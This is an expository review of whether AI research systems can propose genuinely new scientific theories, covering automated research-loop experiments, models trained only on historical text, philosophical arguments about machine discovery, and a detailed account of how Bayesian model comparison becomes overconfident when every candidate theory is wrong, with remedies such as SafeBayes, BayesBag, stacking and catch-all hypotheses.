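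$$\text{probability of a discovery} \leq \beta\,(\hat{\mu} + \text{CE})$$

The derivation treats each training document as one statement, and $\hat{\mu}$ is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by the number of documents. The calibration error, CE, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies of statements. The term $\beta$ is the highest probability, given the training data, that any serious unseen candidate is true. If one document in ten states a fact found nowhere else, calibration is perfect, and $\beta$ is one half, then the expected share of discoveries among the model's statements is at most 5%.

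When the best unseen candidates have a 50% chance of being true ($\beta$ = 50%), we should expect the model to make at least one false statement for every discovery. When $\beta$ is 10%, we should expect at least nine. Theories that overturn a field usually look improbable beforehand, so a model that proposes them would also make many false statements. The output doesn't show which statements are the discoveries, so finding out takes an experiment or some other check.

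Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models trained on data with more one-off facts recovered more answers from test data that was newer than the models' knowledge. But these answers were exact matches to formulas and sequences, and the derivation assumes a finite, fixed set of possible statements. The derivation does not explain how a model might form a new concept, such as that of a molecule that carries instructions, which Galton and Weismann lacked.

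Training may also make unusual ideas rarer. Shalyt and colleagues argue that developers train models to produce thinking that looks good to people who accept a field's consensus, whereas revolutionary work looks wrong to those people until it changes the consensus. They also point out that a large enough search easily produces new ideas, and that judging which one deserves years of work is harder. Drawing more samples helps produce unusual ideas, but it also leaves more ideas to choose among.

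### Whether a research loop adds anything

A language model that is unlikely to produce the right idea in one attempt might reach it in steps, through a cycle of hypothesis, test and revision. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built such a cycle around a language model and then examined its components. The agent had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, write code, test it and reconcile the result with the prediction. A second agent, named after Thomas Kuhn, proposed a radical reframing when the first stopped improving. Their task was to write a program that finds short recurring patterns in DNA where regulatory proteins bind. On data for 132 proteins, the resulting program scored 0.842 and STREME, a standard tool, scored 0.803, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

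To learn which steps had produced this success, Smith preregistered the design and main comparisons of an experiment. Smith tested ten versions of the loop, most with something removed and some added after preregistration. Each version made about ten runs of 15 attempts on a smaller, synthetic test. For comparison, Smith drew single answers from the same model, without feedback or memory of earlier attempts, and calculated the expected best score of 15 such answers.

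Seven of the ten versions failed to beat one pool of single answers, and only one version clearly beat both pools. The complete loop averaged 0.803, below the 0.846 expected from 15 separate draws, and used seven to eight times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The version that beat both pools had a prompt containing little more than the problem, the scoring method and the last attempt. It averaged 0.891, but its lead disappeared on real genomic data that Smith had held back, where its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the complete loop's best and 0.876 for the best single draw.

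The evidence supports a narrower claim than Smith's conclusion that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing". The experiment used one model and one task, with too few runs to rank most of the individual steps. Smith had registered the prediction that stripped-down loops would not beat the complete one, so the opposite result is exploratory. The loop and the single draws may have reached similar scores in different ways, and Smith admits that the design cannot separate a loop's progress from luck. Still, anyone who credits a system's success to its scientific method now has to show that the system does better than repeated sampling on the same budget.

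The experiment also provides evidence about whether agents notice that their theories are incomplete. In the versions that made predictions, the score fell inside the predicted range only 32 to 61% of the time, and most versions usually missed by predicting too high. The predictions did not improve over a run, even when the agent had to account for each miss. A scientist whose predictions kept failing in the same direction would have reason to doubt the ideas behind them. The Kuhn agent did not introduce that doubt either, because it was triggered by a simple count of unsuccessful attempts.

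### Models that have read only old texts

A modern language model is trained on text about relativity, so explaining the theory is little evidence that the model could have invented it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test, now often called an Einstein test. Developers would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling an existing model to ignore everything after 1911 does not reliably remove later knowledge, so developers would have to train a new model from scratch.

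Michael Hla tried a small version of this, training a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla's prompts state the contradiction that the model should resolve and list the assumptions behind it. Historically, the hardest step for physicists was to realize that a puzzling result called for a new theory, and then to identify beliefs so familiar that hardly anyone had thought of them as assumptions. Rejecting the right assumption from a list is still worthwhile, but the model doesn't have to notice the problem itself, and it has fewer possible answers to search.

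Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, correctly names the US president in 1936, even though it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Scans of old books can contain modern library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes. The later training that teaches a model to answer questions often relies on modern models, which bring in modern ideas. Luo's team tried to prevent both problems in TypewriterLM, a model trained on texts up to 1913. They filtered the scans and built the answers used in the later training almost entirely from words in the old documents, but they say that removing every leak remains difficult.

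These models are also weak. Luo and colleagues gave several of them multiple-choice questions in school science, on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Texts end | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model (GPT-1900) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
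| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The questions are modern, so unfamiliar language and later science may explain part of the gap. But *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that even the version of Talkie trained to follow instructions did poorly on fill-in-the-blank questions.

If Hla's model failed to find relativity, that would be weak evidence about language models in general, because a model that cannot answer school science questions would probably fail anyway. Success would also be hard to interpret, since a single leaked paragraph might contain the answer. Fixing one problem tends to worsen the other, because a stronger model needs more text and a larger collection is harder to clean. The supply of old text is also limited.

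Another approach is to disguise historical theories by hiding the names of their quantities. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations. The model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein did with Lorentz's equations. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when the names were visible and 48% when they were hidden, compared with 50% expected by chance. It scored 100% on relativity in both conditions because the algebra is recognizable under any names.

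This result shows that the model depended on names, and memory of the history explains only part of that. Two of the five episodes were invented for the experiment, so the model could not have read about them, yet its accuracy on them still fell from 83% to 25% when the names were removed. Names also identify what a quantity is, which a human physicist would need to know too.

### Zahavy's argument and the replies

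Experiments cannot yet settle whether a language model could have invented relativity, but an argument from principle might. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that it could not. The argument uses a distinction between three kinds of inference, which Zahavy compares to operations on a computer program. Deduction runs a known program on a known input. Induction works out the program from many inputs and outputs. Abduction starts from a surprising output and infers the input, or a new program, that would explain it.

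The argument then goes through general relativity:

1. Induction could not have produced it, because Newton's theory was extremely accurate and the data gave almost no sign of error. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and a system trying to reduce error might well have added an unseen planet.
2. Deduction could not have produced its starting assumptions, because deduction only draws out what assumptions imply.
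3. Einstein reached the crucial assumption by abduction. He imagined a person in free fall, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.
4. Language models have no physical experience on which to base such a thought experiment, so they cannot make this leap.

Zahavy concedes that a modern model might notice that a constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time, and that given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 it could plausibly derive the rest. But Zahavy argues that it could not invent those assumptions. This matters for Hassabis's test because Einstein had his idea about free fall in 1907 and published it well before 1911, so a system trained on everything up to 1911 could simply read it. Unless the testers removed the idea from the training data, they would mostly be testing the derivation, which Zahavy already thinks a machine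 could do.

The first two steps are persuasive about this case, but the last is weaker because it moves from how Einstein found the theory to how anyone must find it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum theory, without Einstein's thought experiment. Balani and Panda add that Max Planck needed no imagined bodily experience to propose, in 1900, that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts proportional to the radiation's frequency.

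Planck's case is less clear than they suggest, because he first found a formula that fitted new measurements and introduced the fixed amounts of energy weeks later to derive it. They present his work as a response to a contradiction inside classical theory, with no data that could have suggested the answer. Shalyt and colleagues class that early formula with Kepler's laws, as an equation that fits the data without explaining them. Symbolic regression might have found the formula, but introducing the assumption behind it was a further step. The example still counts against the idea that a body is necessary, though it does not show that a language model could take that step.

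The philosophers Duede and Friedman defend discovery by machines more directly in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. They argue that accounts based on a discoverer's mental abilities confuse how people usually make discoveries with what a discovery is. In their view, a discoverer either reveals a gap in knowledge or bridges one. Their real example of a machine discovery is a rule for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A language model wrote rules for choosing a bin, a program scored them, and the best went back to the model as examples. After about a million rounds, the system had a new rule that outperformed the standard ones by avoiding small, useless spaces in the bins.

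That system bridged a gap that mathematicians had already described. Duede and Friedman's other machine example, an imagined future program that predicts the shape of a protein, also bridges a gap that was already described. All their examples of revealing a gap involve people. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed an odd signal in a radio telescope's records and pursued it, although she could not explain it. The signal came from the first known pulsar. Duede and Friedman think a suitable program could have done the same, which is plausible, since software already searches data for unusual signals. But Einstein, on Zahavy's account, had almost no such signals to work from.

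Mathematics in 2026 gave much stronger evidence that language models can produce new ideas. An OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields to disprove Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed, using a construction that mathematicians at first found hard to understand. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude and the Lean community certified, followed in November. These results make it hard to argue that a model trained on human writing can only repeat or lightly rearrange it.

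These cases are weaker evidence against Zahavy, who limits the proposed remedy, physical simulation, to the physical sciences but thinks mathematics needs leaps of its own. In each case, people had already posed the question, the axioms were fixed, and the possible answers were known. To refute a respected conjecture, a system must seriously consider that it is false, but that was already one of the possible answers. Shalyt and colleagues observe that Lean can show that a conclusion follows from given axioms but is not designed to recognize when the axioms need replacing. They wrote in July 2026 that no AI had yet made a discovery in physics that rested on a new principle or a new mathematical framework of its own. This does not prove that AI systems cannot make such a discovery.

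### Noticing a gap without being told

Balani and Panda suggest that nothing forces machines to abandon a rule, because they face no penalty for being wrong. They cite tests in which accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as problems about cause and effect became harder, while the spread of the probabilities behind the answers hardly changed. Their explanation, which involves the physics of computation, goes well beyond this evidence. Still, someone watching only that spread would not have known that the answers were getting worse.

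A system could instead look for problems in the existing literature. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes one that reads papers published up to a fixed date and looks for contradictions, claims that rest on a single source, and unexamined assumptions. It turns these into research questions and scores them by what the field did over the next five years. This comes closer to recognizing that a theory is incomplete than Hla's prompts do, because nobody tells the system which contradiction matters.

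The age of the Earth would have been a difficult case for the system. A search for contradictions in 1893 would have found King's observation that the estimated ages of the Sun and the Earth agreed. A search for unexamined assumptions might have questioned Kelvin's reliance on conduction, but the scoring would have marked that question down because physicists ignored Perry's objection for more than five years.

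## How comparing wrong theories can produce false certainty

However a research system gets its theories, it then has to work out how strongly the data support each one. The standard method is Bayesian updating. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that theory is true. It then divides by the total for the whole list:

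$$p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(y \mid M_j)\,p(M_j)}$$

Here $M_1$ to $M_K$ are the theories and $y$ is the data. The division makes the probabilities add up to one, so evidence can only move belief from one theory on the list to another. Suppose an experiment succeeds, and the chance of success was one in a million under one theory and one in a billion under the other. If the two theories were equally probable beforehand, the better one now has a probability of 99.9%. It would also be 99.9% if the chances had been one in two and one in two thousand. The chances affect these probabilities only through their ratio, so the 99.9% doesn't show that the result was nearly impossible under both theories in the first case.

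A system could reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, but it would then need a likelihood for theories nobody has written down.

Statisticians classify modeling problems by whether the true process is among the candidate models, using terms from Bernardo and Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory*. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) defines three cases. A problem is M-closed if the true process is one of the candidates, although nobody knows which. It is M-complete if researchers have a fuller model that they believe but use simpler ones for convenience. It is M-open if they know that the true process is missing and cannot write it down. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) uses M-open more broadly, for any case where the truth lies outside the candidate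 models. The broader sense suits a research system, which may not know that its candidates are incomplete.

In an M-closed problem, updating moves the probability of the true theory toward one as data accumulate. The formula is the same in an M-open problem, and it still returns probabilities that add up to one.

### The least wrong theory on the list

When the truth is missing, belief usually gathers on whichever theory is closest to it. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

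$$D(P^\star \,\|\, P_k) = \mathbb{E}_{P^\star}\!\left[\log \frac{p^\star(y)}{p_k(y)}\right]$$

The fraction divides an observation's probability under the real process $P^\star$ by its probability under the theory $P_k$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that fraction over data from the real process. It is zero if the two probabilities always agree, and it grows when things that often happen are improbable under the theory.

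Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, belief concentrates on the theories with the smallest divergence. Each new observation changes the logarithm of the odds between two theories by, on average, the difference between their divergences. With enough observations, even a small difference therefore makes the odds overwhelmingly favor the theory with the smaller divergence.

Yao and colleagues give an example with eight theories about a measurement. Each theory says the measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the theories put the centre at 1, 2, and so on up to 8. The real centre is 3.4. A theory's divergence from the truth is half the squared distance between its centre and the real one, which is 0.08 for the theory with centre 3 and 0.18 for the one with centre 4. Each measurement therefore adds 0.1, on average, to the log-odds of 3 over 4.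 After 1,000 measurements the odds are typically around $e^{100}$ to one, so the system assigns almost all its probability to a centre of 3, and another million measurements would not bring its estimate any closer to 3.4.

Jewson (2026) notes in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data weaken the influence of the prior but usually cannot correct a wrong model. Jewson also warns that which theory counts as least wrong can depend on details nobody cares about. The divergence used to compare theories heavily penalizes any theory under which an actual observation was very improbable, so removing one outlier can change which theory ranks first.

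Bayesian updating does not always settle on even the least wrong theory. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which about half the points were scattered around a flat line and the rest lay exactly on it. Their models allowed for scatter but assumed it was the same everywhere. The flat line was the least wrong of the candidates, yet as data accumulated, updating favoured increasingly complicated models, which predicted badly. Berk's result and its successors depend on conditions that this fairly simple problem doesn't meet.

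### Two wrong theories about a fair coin

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that a system comparing two equally wrong theories settles on one of them rather than staying undecided. They consider a fair coin and two theories, one that it lands heads 40% of the time and the other that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both theories have a divergence of about 0.0204 from the truth.

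The theories start with equal probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore rises or falls by about 0.405 with each toss. Since the coin is fair, rises and falls are equally likely, so the log-odds follow a random walk.

A random walk has no preferred direction, but it tends to move away from its starting point. After $n$ tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 after 10,000 tosses. A difference of only 12 gives one theory a probability of more than 99%, because $1.5^{12}$ is about 130. Suppose the coin gives 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin. The odds in favour of the 60% theory are then $1.5^{100}$, or about 400 quadrillion to one, even though that theory predicts about 6,000 heads.

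Yang and Zhu's exact figures show that certainty becomes more common with more data:

| Tosses | Runs in which one wrong theory has over 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72.8% |
| 10,000 | 91.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.1% |

Each theory wins half the time. If two laboratories each tossed the same coin 10,000 times, about four times in ten they would end up more than 99% sure of opposite conclusions. A news report on the study, *Bayesian model selection shows extremely polarized behavior when the models are wrong* (2018), compares this to asking a sage whether a grey world is black or white and getting a different, totally confident answer each time.

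The effect is worse for a system that stops as soon as one theory passes 99%. A random walk always reaches a difference of 12 eventually, here after 144 tosses on average. If the coin actually landed heads 60% of the time, the same rule would stop after about 59 tosses on average and choose the right theory in 99% of runs. The final probability would be just over 99% in both cases, so someone who saw only that number could not tell whether the conclusion was sound.

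Exact ties are rare in practice, but near ties cause similar trouble. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% theory with a 42% theory, which is slightly closer to the truth, so the method must eventually favor it. After 1,000 tosses, the method still gave the worse theory, 60%, a probability above 99% in 14.8% of runs. The chance of this error stayed above 1% from 36 to 11,611 tosses. They conclude that the method can become "overconfident before it becomes reliable".

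One can argue that the mistake lies with the user, who left out the fair coin, and not with Bayes' rule, which is only meant for choosing between theories when one of them is true. Yang and Zhu call this view legitimate, but they object that a good method should not be so sensitive to the models someone happens to choose. The argument also doesn't help a research system much, because the missing theory may be one that nobody has thought of.

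### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu took up the problem because of a puzzle in biology. Biologists use Bayesian updating on DNA to work out how species are related, and each possible family tree is a theory. The first such calculation, in 1996, gave a sensible tree for five great apes a probability of 99.99%, from only 739 positions in the DNA. Values close to 100% have since become so common that many papers report a probability only if it is lower. Some of these values must be wrong, because different methods have given near certainty to conflicting trees from the same data.

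To find out how this could happen, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species that had all split from a single point, which biologists call a star tree. No two species were more closely related than any other two. The analysis then had to choose among three wrong trees, each dividing the species into two pairs. It also wrongly assumed that all positions in the DNA changed at the same rate, when some changed faster than others in the simulation.

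The data gave no reason to prefer any of the three trees, so a biologist would hope for the analysis to give each a probability of one third. But as the simulated sequences got longer, the analysis more often gave one of the three nearly all the probability. One tree received more than 99% in 8% of the datasets with the shortest sequences and in 97% of those with the longest.

In another simulation one of the three trees was true, but only just, because the branch separating the two pairs was very short. The analysis still used the wrong account of DNA change. Yang and Zhu generated 1,000 datasets of each size:

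| DNA positions | True tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

The analysis eventually favored the true tree, but a researcher who went from 1,000 to 10,000 positions as a precaution would have been about four times as likely to make a confident mistake.

These results come from simulations, and Yang and Zhu say only that the effect may be a major cause of the suspicious certainty in real studies. Another possible explanation is that neighbouring positions in DNA depend on one another, so a sequence contains less information than the analysis assumes. In that case, probabilities should be more extreme for genes than for DNA that does not code for proteins, where positions are freer to change independently, but Yang and Zhu report the opposite.

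Real data show the same kind of contradiction. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, analysed DNA and protein sequences from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of how sequences change. For each model, they found the set of evolutionary trees that together held 99% of the probability. The simplest model's set shared 0.2% of its probability with one of the other sets and nothing with the other three. When they analysed each half of the data separately, the two results often had little or no overlap, even under the same model.

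Some biologists have suggested giving the star tree a share of the prior probability. This works for the simulated star tree, just as adding a fair coin to the list would solve the coin problem. However, a perfectly simultaneous split may be biologically implausible, and the fix works only if researchers already know what is missing.

### Three ways to temper the confidence

Statisticians have also developed remedies that do not require the missing theory.

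The simplest is to make each observation count for less. The system raises the likelihood to a power $w$ between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

$$p_w(M_k \mid y) \propto p(y \mid M_k)^w\, p(M_k)$$

A learning rate $w$ below 1 corrects for treating the data as more informative than they are when the model is wrong. For the coin, setting $w$ to 0.1 shrinks the effect of each toss on the log-odds from 0.405 to 0.0405. After 10,000 tosses, one of the wrong theories has more than 99% probability in about 26% of runs instead of 91%, but after a million tosses the figure is back to 91%. A fixed learning rate only delays the false certainty, and reducing the rate tenfold means it takes 100 times as many tosses to appear.

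Grünwald and van Ommen therefore choose the rate from the data. Their method, SafeBayes, checks how well the model would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones at different rates. In an example with 100 points around the flat line, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well where ordinary updating did badly. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly any worse than ordinary updating. They say further study is needed to find out whether real data cause the problem they simulated.

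A related correction adjusts the margin of error around a quantity within one theory. When the theory is wrong, a range that should contain the least wrong value 95% of the time may do so much less often. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) replaces the likelihood with an approximation that gives the range the right width. Kelvin assumed that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction, so this kind of correction could at best have given him a more accurate margin around the best-fitting age under that assumption, not around the Earth's actual age.

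To correct for the accidents of a single sample, Huggins and Miller average over resampled data, a method called BayesBag. They build each new dataset by drawing observations at random from the original, putting each one back before the next draw. They run ordinary updating on about 100 such datasets and average the resulting probabilities. In the run with 5,050 heads, ordinary updating gives the 60% theory a probability of almost 100%. Averaging over resamples of 10,000 tosses reduces this to about 84%, and using resamples of 1,000 tosses reduces it to about 62%. Huggins and Miller proved that when two theories are equally wrong and the resamples are small enough, each theory's probability approaches one half as the data grow.

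BayesBag also helps when one wrong theory is clearly better than another. In one calculated example, ordinary updating would overwhelmingly favour the worse theory in about 1 dataset in 50, while BayesBag would give it more than 90% probability in only about 7 in 100,000. On the whale data, the results from different accounts of DNA change typically overlapped by 30 to 50%. However, BayesBag takes roughly 100 times as much computation and gives more cautious conclusions when a theory on the list is right. Its mathematical guarantees cover only independent observations, which excludes most measurements taken over time.

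BayesBag can also help detect a wrong model. Huggins and Miller compare the spread of the averaged results with the spread from ordinary updating, and a large mismatch suggests that the model is wrong. Their index of this mismatch is near 0 when there is no evidence of a problem and close to 1 when the problem is severe. On the whale data, it was 0.84 for the most flexible DNA model but only 0.23 for the simplest. They think the low figure probably understates how wrong the simplest model is. A system that relied on the index would therefore have found the least evidence of a problem in the model that was probably the most wrong.

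Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which drops the question of which theory is true and looks for the blend that predicts best. The system leaves out one observation at a time, predicts it from the others under each theory, and chooses the weights $w_k$ that maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(w_1 q_{1i} + w_2 q_{2i} + \dots + w_K q_{Ki}\right)$$

where $q_{ki}$ is the probability of observation $i$ under theory $k$, given all the other observations, and the weights are not negative and add up to one. This corrects the habit of putting everything on one theory when a combination would predict better. With 5,050 heads, stacking gives the 60% theory a weight of 52.5% and the 40% theory 47.5%, and the blend predicts heads 50.5% of the time. Two false theories together give almost perfect predictions. But the weights are not probabilities of being true, and anyone who read them that way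 would think that the coin must be biased in one direction or the other.

Blending does not always work well. In the example with a centre of 3.4, any mixture of curves centred on different whole numbers is wider than the real curve, so no choice of weights can reproduce it. Stacking is also unreliable with few observations for each adjustable quantity. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that stacking is the best choice in the long run for M-complete problems, but this justification does not apply to M-open ones.

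Stacking does have an advantage when theories come from a language model, which may propose the same idea many times in different words. If each version gets its own share of the prior, ordinary updating favours an idea because it appears often. Yao and colleagues showed this by adding copies of the theory with centre 4 to their list. With 15 measurements, ordinary updating gave more weight to the copies and predicted worse, while the stacked predictions stayed the same.

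### Errors that every theory shares

All three remedies work in the coin example because the two theories err in opposite directions. Different samples then favour different theories, and a blend can cancel the errors. Neither happens if the theories err in the same direction. Suppose the list contains only the 40% and 42% theories, and a fair coin gives 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Ordinary updating makes the 42% theory practically certain. With a learning rate of 0.1, that theory's probability is still more than 99.9%, and BayesBag with resamples of 1,000 tosses gives it more than 99%. Stacking puts all the weight on it, since any blend with the 40% theory would predict even fewer heads.

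Kelvin's explanations all assumed a rigid Earth, so this case is closer to his situation than the original coin example is. A research system that gets all its theories from one language model could easily be in the same position.

Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, take a stricter view than most of this literature. They call a model misspecified if the analyst is unwilling to act as if it were correct. If a model is seriously wrong in this sense, they think an ordinary Bayesian analysis of it is usually not meaningful. Under their definition, the analyst must judge whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose, which cannot be determined from the probabilities. Jewson notes that a better model would remove many of the difficulties, but even some very complex models may be misspecified.

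For the coin, comparing the theory with the raw count would be enough to show the problem. The 42% theory predicts 4,200 heads, give or take 50, but the coin gave 5,000. This check doesn't require a second theory, so it works even if no better theory is on the list.

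## Giving a probability to theories nobody has proposed

An obvious remedy for false certainty is to give some probability to the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. A system that omits this hypothesis has in effect given it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise because Bayesian updating multiplies the existing probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving a probability of zero for logical falsehoods and a probability of one for logical truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

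Choosing the size of the reserve is easier than deciding how to update it when data arrive. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example in which a food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant for *Salmonella*. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive. The probability of that result is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen, and $0.2^5$, or about one in 3,000, for a careless one. If the inspector began by considering the two equally likely, she is now 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is careless.

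Suppose that she had instead reserved 10% for the catch-all and split the rest evenly. To update, she needs the probability of five positive tests if neither theory is true. But the catch-all covers contaminated test strips, which would make every test positive, as well as a kitchen so clean that five positives would be almost impossible. Its likelihood is an average over all such possibilities, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can list them all. The result depends almost entirely on the number she picks:

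| Assumed chance of five positives under the catch-all | Probability of the catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 32 (every pattern of results equally likely) | 95.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.07% |

*The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reproduces an argument about this between Lindley and another statistician, George Barnard. Barnard insisted that hypotheses must be defined well enough to yield probabilities for the data. Lindley thought this was a distraction. In his view, a posterior probability compares only the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and if somebody thinks of a new one, "of course we bring it in". That is sensible, but Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to add a new hypothesis.

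### Adding a theory to the list

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that scientists should include a catch-all for theories nobody has proposed, but not give it a probability. In 1992 John Earman discussed a more definite scheme, in which a new theory is "shaven off" from the catch-all. The new theory takes its starting probability from the catch-all, and the probabilities of the older theories don't change. Earman was not satisfied with this, partly because later theories would start with less and less. If the catch-all starts at 20% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 10% and the tenth gets about 0.02%, only because it was proposed later.

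Ruhmkorff also objects that shaving off always shrinks the reserve after a discovery, when perhaps the reserve should grow. Finding a plausible theory that everyone had missed is a reason to suspect that there are more.

Wenmackers and Romeijn follow Shimony and leave the unknown numbers as symbols. Let $\tau$ be the prior probability of the catch-all and $x$ the probability it gives to the data. Theory $i$ has likelihood $L_i$, and $p_i$ is the prior it would have if the list were complete. Then

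$$P(H_i \mid y) = \frac{(1-\tau)\,p_i L_i}{(1-\tau)\sum_j p_j L_j + \tau x}$$

Nobody can calculate this, because $\tau$ and $x$ have no definite values. But dividing one theory's probability by another's cancels both symbols, so the inspector can conclude that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one without assigning a probability to either.

When a new theory turns up, she gives it the prior it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. She then applies the old evidence to it and scales the older theories down together, which preserves the ratios between them. Suppose she now thinks of contaminated test strips and treats all three theories as equally probable beforehand:

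| Theory | After five positives, two theories | Same evidence, three theories |
|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 0.00003% | 0.00000001% |
| Careless kitchen | 99.99997% | 0.03% |
| Contaminated strips | not on the list | 99.97% |

She has tested no further dishes, yet the probability of the careless-kitchen theory has dropped from near certainty to about 1 in 3,000. It is still 3.2 million times as probable as the careful-kitchen theory. The prior probability of contamination matters less than one might expect. Even if she had set it at only one in a thousand, the probability of contamination would now be 86%.

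This procedure is risky because whoever proposes the new theory has already seen the data. Suppose a fair coin is tossed ten times. A theory that the coin had to produce exactly the observed sequence gives the data a probability of 1, while the true theory gives them a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the two theories have equal priors, the fitted theory ends up with a posterior probability of 99.9%. The next toss has an even chance of refuting it, but a language model can immediately write another theory that fits all eleven tosses.

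*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that, for this reason, Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses a guarantee that ordinary updating has. When the true theory is on the list, ordinary updating's predictions eventually match that theory's. The paper offers a "forward-looking" method that restores a version of the guarantee by giving new theories no credit for old data. That would protect a research system against large numbers of theories tailored to old data, but it has a serious drawback, since general relativity would have gained no credit for explaining the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

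Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their probabilities are conditional on the true theory being on the current list. The same condition applies to research agents such as EpiCompass, whose beliefs cover only the hypotheses they have explored. Wenmackers and Romeijn also leave the decision to look for a new theory outside their model. The inspector looked for one because she judged, without any calculation using $\tau$ and $x$, that five positives would have been a remarkable coincidence even in a careless kitchen.

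### When a failed search counts as evidence

If the data cannot fix the probability of the catch-all, perhaps the record of the search can. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether a theory gains support when scientists have looked hard for a rival and found none. They consider a rival to be a theory that meets the same constraints, explains the same data and makes different predictions about future experiments. Changing the value of a parameter is not enough. They call a theory adequate if it agrees with all past and future observations, which is weaker than being true. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

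1. For any given number of rivals, the failed search has no further bearing on whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem, which includes the limits of scientists' skill and equipment, is independent of the number of rivals.
3. Additional rivals never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Additional rivals never make it more likely that the theory in hand is adequate.
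5. At least two numbers of rivals are possible for which the larger number makes both an adequate theory and, at some level of difficulty, a failed search strictly less likely.

They prove from these premises that the failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The proof works even for someone who suspects, but is not certain, that there are infinitely many rivals.

The theorem does not establish how much failing to find a rival raises a theory's probability of being adequate. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or many, and has a 90% chance of being adequate if it has none and a 20% chance if it has many. Its overall chance of being adequate is 55%. If, when many rivals exist, scientists would miss all of them 40% of the time, their failure to find one raises this chance to 70%. If they search so badly that they would miss all of them 95% of the time,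 it rises only to 56%.

Dawid and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a failed search also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for current science, perhaps more strongly than it supports the theory. They found no general way to rule out this possibility.

The best example given for this argument is the Higgs mechanism, in which a field that fills all of space gives elementary particles their mass. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that nothing else could account for their data, and in 2012 the Large Hadron Collider produced the particle they expected. They were confident in the general principle but did not claim to know whether there was one such field or several, or whether the particle would be elementary or made of smaller parts. A research system using the argument would likewise do better to apply it to a broad mechanism than to one detailed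 model.

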